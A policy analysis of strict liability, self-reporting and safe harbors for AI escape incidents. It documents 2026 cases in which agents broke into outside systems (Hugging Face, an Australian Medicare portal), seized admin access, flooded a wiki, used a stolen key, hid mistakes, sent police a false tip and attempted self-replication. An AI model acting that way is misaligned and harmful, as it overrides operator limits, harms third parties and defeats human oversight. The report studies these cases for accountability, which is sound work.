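# Would heavy liability for escaped AI systems lead developers to hide incidents? Strict liability, self-reporting and safe harbors

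## What is an AI escape incident, and what would strict liability for one mean?

An AI escape incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside the boundary its operator set, for example by reaching computers it had no permission to touch or by copying itself. Such events became a practical matter in 2026, when some AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of the closed computing environments where companies train and test them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorized action that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached somebody outside the company.

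Under one proposal, strict liability, the developer (the company that trains and controls the model) would pay for the harm an escaped system causes, however careful the developer had been. But outsiders often cannot tell that an AI system caused the damage, let alone whose system it was. The developer may be the only party that knows, and it has a reason to stay silent if it must pay in full once the truth comes out. Lawmakers in other fields have addressed the same problem with safe harbors, which are rules that remove or reduce a legal consequence for those who meet stated conditions, such as prompt and full reporting.

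### Escapes, control incidents and near misses

On October 16, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance for organizations that train and test highly capable agents. Its central term is "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now use in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the task's scope or maintain human oversight.

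Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself and need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an AI system moving physical machinery without authorization, contacting outside parties and making unauthorized payments.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The definition therefore excludes an agent that obeys malicious commands hidden in a web page, a trick known as prompt injection. The TechRadar contributor calls this a blind spot for potential victims. He has a point where liability is concerned, because the owner of a wrecked server loses the same data whether or not a third party hijacked the agent. The ordinary meaning of "escape", action outside the operator's boundary, covers both cases.

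A near miss, in the agencies' sense, is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a likely example, which OpenAI disclosed on November 18. One of its agents wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, then never ran them. (One could argue that writing the scripts was already a significant uninstructed action. The line is not sharp.)

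Researchers often draw the line at harm instead. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count an event as a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, looks around another company's server and leaves without damaging anything, NIST would class that as a full control incident, while Wei and Heim would class it as a near miss. It is probably not a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes that term as depending mainly on realized harm. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" would cover it only in special circumstances, chiefly if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and had materially raised the risk of catastrophe by doing so.

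The choice matters because harmless events make up most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody has comparable figures for AI.

"Loss of control" is a related term that covers more serious situations. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If an agent gets out of a test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later, it has escaped, but the incident may not have come close to a loss of control.

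### Unauthorized replication

The most serious kind of escape is unauthorized replication, in which an AI system makes running copies of itself. To do this, the system has to move its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, to another machine and start the model there. After that, shutting down the original no longer ends the incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the federal guidance recommends paying particular attention to channels for copying weights, presumably for this reason.

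No confirmed case of lasting unauthorized AI replication outside a laboratory was public by late November 2026. The closest is an experiment by Palisade Research, a company that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le* (2026) reported in May that Palisade told several language models to find security holes and copy their own weights to neighboring servers, and that some attempts succeeded. But the models were following instructions, and the researchers had built the network with deliberate weaknesses. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, said that a modern model can exceed 100 gigabytes, and that moving one across a real corporate network would create traffic that IT staff could easily spot. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quoted another expert who called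 self-replication by something as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, "not currently feasible".

Size is less of an obstacle for small models. Anthropic researchers warned in October that such models could soon form worms that spread by themselves across insecure household devices. However, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026) noted that current systems remain unreliable, and Hetzscholdt (2026) judged in *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* that fully independent replication "remains unproven".

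Some rumors of AI escapes go beyond this evidence. When outages hit the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations: a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Still, the lack of a public case is limited evidence that no escape has occurred, because a developer might not know it had lost track of a copy, or might know and not disclose it.

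### Negligence and strict liability in one example

Suppose a developer tests an agent in a closed environment. The developer blocks all internet access except to a short list of sites, monitors what the agent does and has outside auditors check the arrangement. The agent finds a software flaw that nobody knew about, reaches the internet, breaks into a hospital's network and wipes the patient records. Rebuilding them costs the hospital $40 million.

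Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents in common-law countries. Under it the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the loss. American courts sometimes treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs, known as the Hand formula after the judge Learned Hand. In its modern form, a developer should take a precaution if

B < ΔP × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, ΔP the amount by which it lowers the probability of the accident, and L the loss if the accident happens. Say that a second layer of isolation would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of this escape from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is 0.04 × $40 million, or $1.6 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer was not negligent to leave it out, and the hospital bears the whole $40 million. Had the second layer cost $1 million, leaving it out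 would have been negligent and the developer would owe the money.

Under strict liability the developer owes the $40 million in both versions of the story, because having taken care is no defense. The hospital must still prove that the developer's system caused the loss and how large the loss was. The $40 million would be compensatory damages, which repay what the victim lost. Punitive damages, which courts add as punishment, normally require something worse than an accident.

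Strict liability goes back to an escape of water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner's new reservoir had flooded a neighbor's mine, and the mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting.

The hospital also needs to know less to win under strict liability, mainly whose agent it was. To win in negligence, it needs to know what happened inside the developer before the escape, including the test plan, the alerts and the decision to do without a second layer.

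### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The concrete proposal is a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The bill is a template that binds nobody until a state legislature enacts it. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents it as an extension of the strict liability rule for blasting to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Victims today may also try product liability, but courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, according to the institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026).

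The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a bill, designates the development, training and release of a frontier model as abnormally dangerous. Because development and training count, the bill would cover an escape from an internal test even if the company had never released the model. The developer also could not plead that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design, which is the first defense one would expect after an escape.

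The bill covers companies that have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that develop, maintain or control a model capable of catastrophic harm. The threshold is in brackets so that each state can choose its own. The bill also covers parent companies that manage the work day to day, but not passive investors. Businesses that only use or resell a model, cloud providers, end users and universities are exempt unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer. If one developer builds on another's model, a victim can recover the full sum from either, and the two developers then divide the cost between themselves.

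Liability starts only at catastrophic harm, for which Tsalidis sets four alternative thresholds:

- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more;
- property damage above $1 billion within twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no number attached.

Deaths and injuries may come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A developer deciding whether to disclose a small escape therefore cannot be sure that the law will continue to treat it as small.

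The bill would help the hospital in the example only if the hospital could show a disruption of critical infrastructure, meaning assets whose loss would be debilitating for the country or the state. A single hospital would probably struggle to meet that definition, though a regional network might succeed. Otherwise the hospital would have to prove negligence under existing law, which the bill leaves in place. The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 also appear to have fallen well short of the thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage, so the proposed rule would have changed nothing for the typical escape so far.

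Victims would have six years to sue from the day they discovered the injury or reasonably should have. The wording leaves unclear whether that period begins when a victim knows of its loss but not who caused it. For example, a hospital network might find its records gone without knowing that an AI system was responsible. On a literal reading, the six years would begin that day, and a developer that kept quiet for long enough would escape the claim. Keeping quiet would still be risky, because courts in many states suspend the time limit when a defendant fraudulently conceals its part. Harm that takes years to notice would extend the period in which the developer could be sued. If an agent alters records in 2027 and nobody could reasonably have noticed until 2031, victims could sue until 2037.

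Besides damages, the state attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation. That cap would not apply where critical infrastructure is involved. The bill does not require anyone to report an escape, nor does it reduce liability for a developer that reports one.

### Four protections that go by one name

People who propose such a discount usually call it a safe harbor, but the term covers at least four different protections. Suppose the developer tells a regulator about the hospital the next day.

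Immunity would remove the penalty entirely. If it covered only government penalties, the hospital could still sue for its $40 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would go much further. It would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer would have this immunity even if it never reported an escape.

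A discount is a reduced penalty. For example, the attorney general might ask for $1 million instead of $5 million. Competition authorities use the term leniency when they reduce or waive the penalty for a wrongdoer who confesses and cooperates. Leniency also does not affect the hospital's claim unless the law provides otherwise.

Use immunity and privilege limit how the report itself can be used. Use immunity is a promise that nobody will use the report against the party that made it. Privilege is a rule that keeps a document out of evidence or out of an opponent's hands. The hospital can still prove the underlying facts from other evidence, such as its own server logs if they point to the developer.

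Confidentiality restricts who may read the report, so a regulator might read it and fine the developer while the hospital and the press learn nothing. Confidentiality could be worth more to the developer than any discount on the fine, because it may keep the hospital from learning the one fact that a strict-liability claim depends on.

Actual systems mix these. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, as Wei and Heim describe it, combines confidentiality with a limit on use. Staff remove identifying details from reports, and the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports for enforcement. Wei and Heim also observe that learning from accidents and holding companies accountable tend to require opposite designs, and that few reporting systems attempt both.

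### Three kinds of silence

All four protections are meant for a developer that knows what happened. But a developer may also fail to report an escape because it did not look for one, or looked and missed it, and no reward can get it to report what it does not know.

Developers partly choose whether to look for incidents. Người Đô Thị's *Rogue AI 2026*, a Vietnamese version of a Financial Times investigation, reports that a safety alert at OpenAI on June 27 flagged the agents' message board and their route into the company's internal network. OpenAI continued the evaluation run without automated safety review or monitoring of the agents' decisions, and in July agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

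A company that monitors its systems can still miss an incident. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18 went undetected for 72 days. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That study covered incidents in running services, so the figure does not apply directly to escapes, but developers also rely on automated monitors to detect escapes.

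Concealment means knowing about an incident and not disclosing it, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from the other two cases. TechRadar reports further delays, with OpenAI notifying Australia 84 days after a breach there and Google taking roughly four months to confirm one that its Gemini model committed in May. These intervals alone don't show how long either company knew before it spoke, or how much of the time it spent finding out what its agents had done.

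## How have AI escape incidents come to light so far?

Enough dates are public for several 2026 incidents to separate the time a developer took to notice an escape from the time it then took to tell anyone. OpenAI, for example, took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. It recorded the breach internally within 55 days, then took at least 29 more to send an email.

The table leaves out near misses, such as the email-copying scripts that OpenAI disclosed on November 18. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

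| Case and date | When the developer found out | Who found it | When the affected party or government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 19 (alert), July 20 (link to Hugging Face) | Hugging Face first, OpenAI separately | Hugging Face noticed within days; OpenAI admitted its part on July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
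| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 18–19 | By August 12 | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | September 10 | September 24, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts, before September | Reportedly weeks before September 5 | Outside researchers published it first | European Commission by September 7 | September 4, from the researchers |
| Six OpenAI "misalignment" cases, some from October 2025 and April 2026 | May 25 to August 9 | OpenAI | Unclear | September 16 |
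| Anthropic models breach three organizations, from April | July | Anthropic, reviewing transcripts | Unclear | July 30 |
| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications, August 2025 and May 2026 (dates disputed) | Late September | Anthropic | October 8 or 9 | October 9 |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip, July 18 | September 28 | Anthropic | October 7 | October 9 |
| Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies, May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Confirmed around September |
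| Meta, date unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Months after the event |

### What victims and outsiders noticed

Hugging Face detected the agents itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that software that uses a language model to screen the company's security logs flagged the break-in. Staff then used AI tools to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not whose it was or which model powered it. They reported the attack to law enforcement.

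The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on July 19 concerned odd activity inside OpenAI's network, and nothing yet tied it to Hugging Face. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

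OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and published its first statement a day later (OpenAI, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, counts roughly ten days from the intrusion, but almost all of that delay was due to late detection. The case is weak evidence of candor because staying silent would have been risky. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion publicly and to law enforcement, and it held a clue that pointed to OpenAI.

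OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. After the June 27 alert, another came on July 5, when investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. The unauthorized internet access in May was already an escape in the ordinary sense of the word, and somebody at OpenAI knew of it about three months before the company described it in the August 26 report. A single date for when "the developer" found out can therefore mislead, because one team may know about an escape when the people responsible for reporting it do not.

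Other victims noticed far less. A spam filter caught the false tip in Philadelphia, and the police did not know that an AI system had sent it. The visa applications were incomplete, so the State Department did not process them. The Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. Even in the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI identified more affected parties from its own records. On July 28 it reported that its agents had used accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying service owners.

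Third parties discovered the German wiki case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The research lab Transluce also recorded a failed, rudimentary attack on the US Department of Education's website. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* describes the agents responsible only as presumably linked to OpenAI.

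An outsider has a fair chance of catching an escape that leaves thousands of traces where somebody looks. A single web form submission or a quiet visit to a statistics server is much harder to recognize as the work of an escaped agent, and in those cases the developer's records were the only practical way to find out what had happened.

### Late detection

Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came from late detection. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a police page about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, it submitted a tip claiming it had seen someone matching a description. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not prohibited filling in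 forms.

Anthropic found the submission 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, without separating the time spent on each. The complaint is fair from their point of view, since they could do nothing about a false tip in either period. But a reward for prompt reporting could have shortened only the last nine days.

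Anthropic found most of the cases it published in October by rereading old transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models did. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's account of the search. The search began in July with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was meant to be off. Anthropic then extended it to tests that deliberately allowed internet access, looking first for incidents as severe as those it had already reported and later for milder ones, which would include a false tip in a web form.

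The July stage of the review found the three breached organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to July 30 and the tests back to April, so the earliest breach must have gone unnoticed for at least two months. If the review found all three, Anthropic knew about them for at most 29 days before it published. It is unclear when Anthropic told the three organizations.

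The visa applications may have gone unnoticed for longest. A State Department official cited by PJ Media said 19 were submitted in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to a White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The 19 applications therefore went unnoticed for about thirteen months if PJ Media's dates are right, or one or two months if HuffPost Greece's are. The 2025 date seems somewhat more likely because PJ Media, though an opinion site, attributes its dates to a named department, while HuffPost Greece refers to foreign press reports. Nobody disputes that Anthropic told officials within about two and a half weeks of finding out.

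### Late disclosure after detection

The Medicare breach is the best-documented case of a developer taking weeks to disclose an incident it knew about. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on November 23. The agent, working on a task about medical spending, broke into the portal early on June 19 Australian time (June 18 in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, at 2:42 a.m., it emailed a mailbox that takes security tips from the public.

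The 29 days from August 12 to that email are a minimum, since the team may have found the breach earlier. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, and the email contained specific findings about what the agent had read and created on the server. Yet the agency, Services Australia, took only four days after opening the email to confirm that the weakness was real. The comparison is a little unfair because its staff had OpenAI's description to work from, but OpenAI could still have sent a short warning in August and provided details later.

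Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. The second criticism was reasonable, because the message went to a mailbox that Services Australia's security team checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there read it.

The Australian government then added its own delays. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. On September 18 Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, wrote that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". The public learned of it on September 24, when Albanese spoke to reporters in New York, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. That was two weeks after OpenAI had told the government. Victims can have their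 own reasons to want an incident kept quiet. Anthropic left the affected organizations out of its October report because some of them asked it to. So the date the public hears of an incident is a poor measure of how open the developer was.

For a second set of late disclosures the dates come from OpenAI itself. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported on the batch on September 16. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates:

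- May 25 for several cases, or 114 days before publication;
- July 9 for a case in which models hid mistakes from users, or 69 days;
- August 9 for a case in which a model added unrelated instructions to its summaries, or 38 days.

Some of these incidents are not escapes. For example, a model that hides a mistake in a summary misbehaves inside its boundary. But one model found an exposed access key online and used it without authorization while answering a question about earnings in a California county. Another uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, dates what appears to be the same upload to October 2025. If it is the same upload, OpenAI missed it for about seven months and then took almost four more months to publish it.

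Part of this has a fairly innocent explanation. According to Financial Express, OpenAI had planned to publish less often, with several cases at a time. Nobody outside the company needed a warning about most of them, so batching did little harm, but the owner of the access key did need one.

The wiki case looks worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. If so, this would be the clearest example of a developer keeping quiet until outsiders published. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. Without that date, it is unclear whether OpenAI informed the regulator in confidence while staying silent in public, or filed only after the researchers had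 forced it to.

OpenAI responded with a voluntary timetable, also published on September 16. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party, have no deadline. The Medicare breach would probably have been a complex case. Two days after the announcement, a member of the Australian minister's staff was asking which track applied to the portal. The timetable is therefore least strict for escapes that have victims, although those investigations do take longer.

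### Cases with too few dates to sort

Google's case cannot be placed in either group without knowing when the company noticed the breach. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach, which suggests it did so in September. If Google noticed in May, it kept quiet for most of that time, but if it noticed in August, it was no slower than OpenAI was with Australia.

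Less is known about Meta. The Indian Express lists Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months after they happened, but it is unclear how much of that time the companies were unaware of them. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents interacted in unintended ways with websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but it is also unclear how long OpenAI took to notice.

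### How far this evidence goes

The table includes only incidents that the developer disclosed or somebody else found, so it cannot show what share of escapes developers hide. There are hints that more incidents have occurred than the table lists. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, US Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about a staff member's remark in Time that contrasted the view from outside ("a big warning shot") with "related incidents" inside the company (Blumenthal 2026). OpenAI published its six cases a week later, but it is unclear whether the staff member was referring to those.

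The table also makes delays look shorter than they are. Suppose an escape happens at time t and comes to light after a delay of D. Someone who draws up a list at time T will include it only if

D ≤ T − t

An escape in July 2026 can appear on a list made in late November only if its delay, D, is at most about four and a half months. Slower cases are still missing from the list, which lowers the average delay and makes recent months seem to have had fewer escapes than they did. If Anthropic's model did file most of its visa applications in August 2025, the public heard about them about fourteen months later. With the same delay, an escape in July 2026 would surface in September 2027.

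OpenAI began its large review because of the Hugging Face affair, according to Information Age, and that review uncovered the Medicare breach. Anthropic began its own review in the same month, perhaps for the same reason. Many of the incidents in the table may therefore have come to light because one victim had unusually good monitoring. If the agents had picked a company that did not read its logs, OpenAI might still not have found the record of the Medicare breach in its own. The rush of disclosures between July and October therefore does not mean that escapes became more common in those months.

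No strict liability statute for escaped AI systems was in force in any of these cases. Developers were subject to negligence and computer-crime law when they decided what to disclose. The Medicare and wiki cases show that a company can be slow to disclose an incident even without the threat of strict liability, but there are no developers under strict liability to compare them with. The harm was also small. Anthropic described the impact of its October cases as minimal, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the Medicare breach "relatively minor". A developer that owes little in damages has little to lose by disclosing an incident. The worry about concealment is greatest for escapes that could cost a developer a billion dollars, and no public case yet involves one.

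Developers faced some legal risk. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the July case would raise questions about liability, and a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology later sued OpenAI over it. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". OpenAI's technical report also mentions outside lawyers and experts retained to assist them, a common arrangement when American companies want legal privilege to cover an investigation's documents. OpenAI still published the detailed report, so fear of lawsuits evidently did not keep the company silent once Hugging Face knew.

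Developers could have other motives for the same delays, such as protecting their reputation or a planned sale of shares. But a planned sale could also encourage early disclosure. Bad news may lower the share price, but investors may punish a company more if the news comes out later from someone else. Financial Express presented OpenAI's new openness as groundwork for the company's delayed stock market listing. Anthropic disclosed its visa applications 17 days before it announced its own planned listing.

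Fear of the government may also discourage developers from reporting incidents. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted by particular governmental bodies" because of its positions on AI policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. A company with that worry has a reason to hesitate before telling a federal agency about an escape, even if it would owe the agency no damages.

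The dates alone are not enough to tell these motives apart. OpenAI's internal messages between August 12 and September 10 might be, for instance if they showed that lawyers held back a notice engineers had already finished. The papers tabled in Canberra come from the Australian government's files rather than OpenAI's.

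## When does a firm gain by hiding an incident?

A developer that finds an escape in its own records can report it or keep quiet. In economists' models, which simplify this choice by considering only money, a firm keeps quiet when reporting would cost it more than the expected cost of being found out. Lawmakers can therefore get firms to report by reducing what they pay when they do. This need not weaken the incentive to prevent the harm.

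### Why a cheaper penalty can leave deterrence intact

The standard model comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A firm decides whether to do something that benefits it and harms others. An authority checks each firm with probability p, learns the truth about those it checks, and fines the guilty ones an amount s. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that a 30 percent chance of losing $100 million is as bad for it as a certain loss of $30 million. Now the authority offers a lower fine, r, to any firm that confesses before a check. A guilty firm confesses if

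r ≤ ps

With s at $100 million and p at 0.3, the authority can set r at $30 million, or slightly less so that firms prefer to report. The certain fine then equals the average fine for staying silent, so the offer doesn't change which firms commit the act. A firm that would gain $20 million still avoids it, and one that would gain $50 million still goes ahead. But the authority no longer has to check the firms that confess. The same argument applies to accidents, which are closer to an escape because a firm takes precautions and reports harm only if it occurs.

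The discount for self-reporting works only if the authority keeps checking firms that report nothing. If it stopped, the probability p of catching a firm that hides an incident would fall to zero, and so would the highest fine any firm would volunteer to pay.

A developer might also confess to less than it did. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to acts of different severity and find that the authority should still check some firms that admit to minor ones. Suppose a firm has $100 million in assets, and the fine for confessing is $30 million for the worst act and $10 million for a minor one. The authority then checks 30 percent of the firms that report nothing, 22 percent of those that report the minor act, and none of those that report the worst. A firm that did the worst but admits only to the minor act pays $10 million and runs a 22 percent risk of losing its other $90 million. Its expected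 loss is about $30 million, the same as if it had confessed fully. So a developer that reports a brief, harmless escape should still expect an occasional inspection.

These fines go to the state, and the basic model treats collecting them as free. Damages are different because they compensate a victim. If a developer whose agent wiped $40 million worth of hospital records could report it and pay only 30 percent of the damages, the hospital would get $12 million and lose the other $28 million unless somebody else paid. On average, the hospital would be no worse off than if the developer stayed silent and it had a 30 percent chance of recovering the full sum. But a hospital that knows who wiped its records is unlikely to accept $12 million as equivalent to that chance.

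Arun Malik's *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993) reaches a more cautious result. In Malik's model, a firm's pollution depends partly on chance, the regulator measures it with some error, and both audits and penalties cost money. Heyes's survey of the field, *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000), sums up the outcome as fewer audits but more frequent punishment. Whether self-reporting saves money therefore depends on which of the two costs more. According to Cohen's *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (1998), Malik finds that self-reporting lowers costs if audits are expensive, the highest possible fine is low, or the regulator wants a great deal of effort from the firm. It tends to raise costs if penalties are expensive to collect or the regulator's own monitoring is very accurate.

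AI escapes meet the first condition fairly well. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of billions of runs, and an outside auditor would have to search records on the same scale. But damages are expensive to collect, since a lawsuit over a wrecked hospital network could take years. Malik's result therefore gives less support to a liability rule than to a schedule of fixed fines.

*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes 1999) adds cleanup to the model. A silent firm cleans up only if the authority catches it, while a firm that reports always cleans up to the extent that this is worth the cost. Innes also finds that the state can raise the penalty for silence at no cost to itself, presumably because firms report and the state seldom has to impose it. With a higher penalty, the authority can get the same deterrence from fewer checks.

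### A rule for one developer

For a developer that already knows about an escape, these results reduce to a short calculation. Five quantities enter it:

- L, the damages the developer owes;
- d, the share of them it must pay if it reports;
- q, the probability that somebody discovers an unreported escape and traces it to the developer;
- m, the multiplier on damages if that happens, for example because a court adds punitive damages;
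- c, the expected cost of hiding that does not depend on the size of the damages, such as lost contracts, fines and the risk of prosecution.

The developer reports if

dL ≤ qmL + c

The left side is the cost of reporting and the right side the expected cost of hiding. Take full liability (d = 1), a detection probability of 0.3, a multiplier of 1.5 and a fixed cost of $200 million. These are illustrative values, since nobody has measured them for AI companies. Hiding then costs 0.45L plus $200 million, and the developer is better off hiding once

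L > $200 million / (1 − 0.45) ≈ $364 million

| Damages | Cost of reporting under full liability | Expected cost of hiding | Largest share of damages at which reporting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | $218 million | 100% |
| $364 million | $364 million | $364 million | 100% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $650 million | 65% |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $4.7 billion | 47% |

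For the wiped hospital records, the fixed cost of hiding is high enough that the developer saves $178 million by reporting. At $1 billion in damages, it saves $350 million by hiding. Each further dollar of damages adds a full dollar to the cost of reporting but only 45 cents to the cost of hiding. Heavier liability therefore has little effect on disclosure until that difference adds up to more than the fixed cost of hiding, after which the incentive to hide grows. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability for property damage only above $1 billion. With these numbers, the developer would prefer to hide every incident above that threshold.

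A discount can reverse this. If a developer that reports owes only 40 percent of the damages, each extra dollar of damages adds 40 cents to the cost of reporting and 45 cents to the cost of hiding. The developer then reports no matter how large the damages are, as long as it can pay them.

But a flat discount also rewards developers that would have reported anyway. The hospital's $40 million would fall to $16 million, and neither the hospital nor the public would learn anything extra. The developer would also have less reason to prevent such an escape. Based on the last column of the table, keeping deterrence unchanged would require no discount below $364 million, 35 percent at $1 billion and 53 percent at $10 billion. The largest disasters would then get the largest percentage discounts, which a legislature may find hard to defend in public.

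The other way to encourage reporting is to increase the penalty for hiding an incident. At a detection probability of 0.3, a developer under full liability would always report if the multiplier were above 3.3. Punitive damages in the United States may not be able to reach that level. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that when compensatory damages are already substantial, punitive damages of the same amount may be the constitutional limit. That would put the multiplier at about 2 and raise the threshold only from $364 million to $500 million. A legislature could add separate civil penalties, but the model bill's ordinary cap of $5 million per violation would add little to sums of this size.

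### How likely is discovery?

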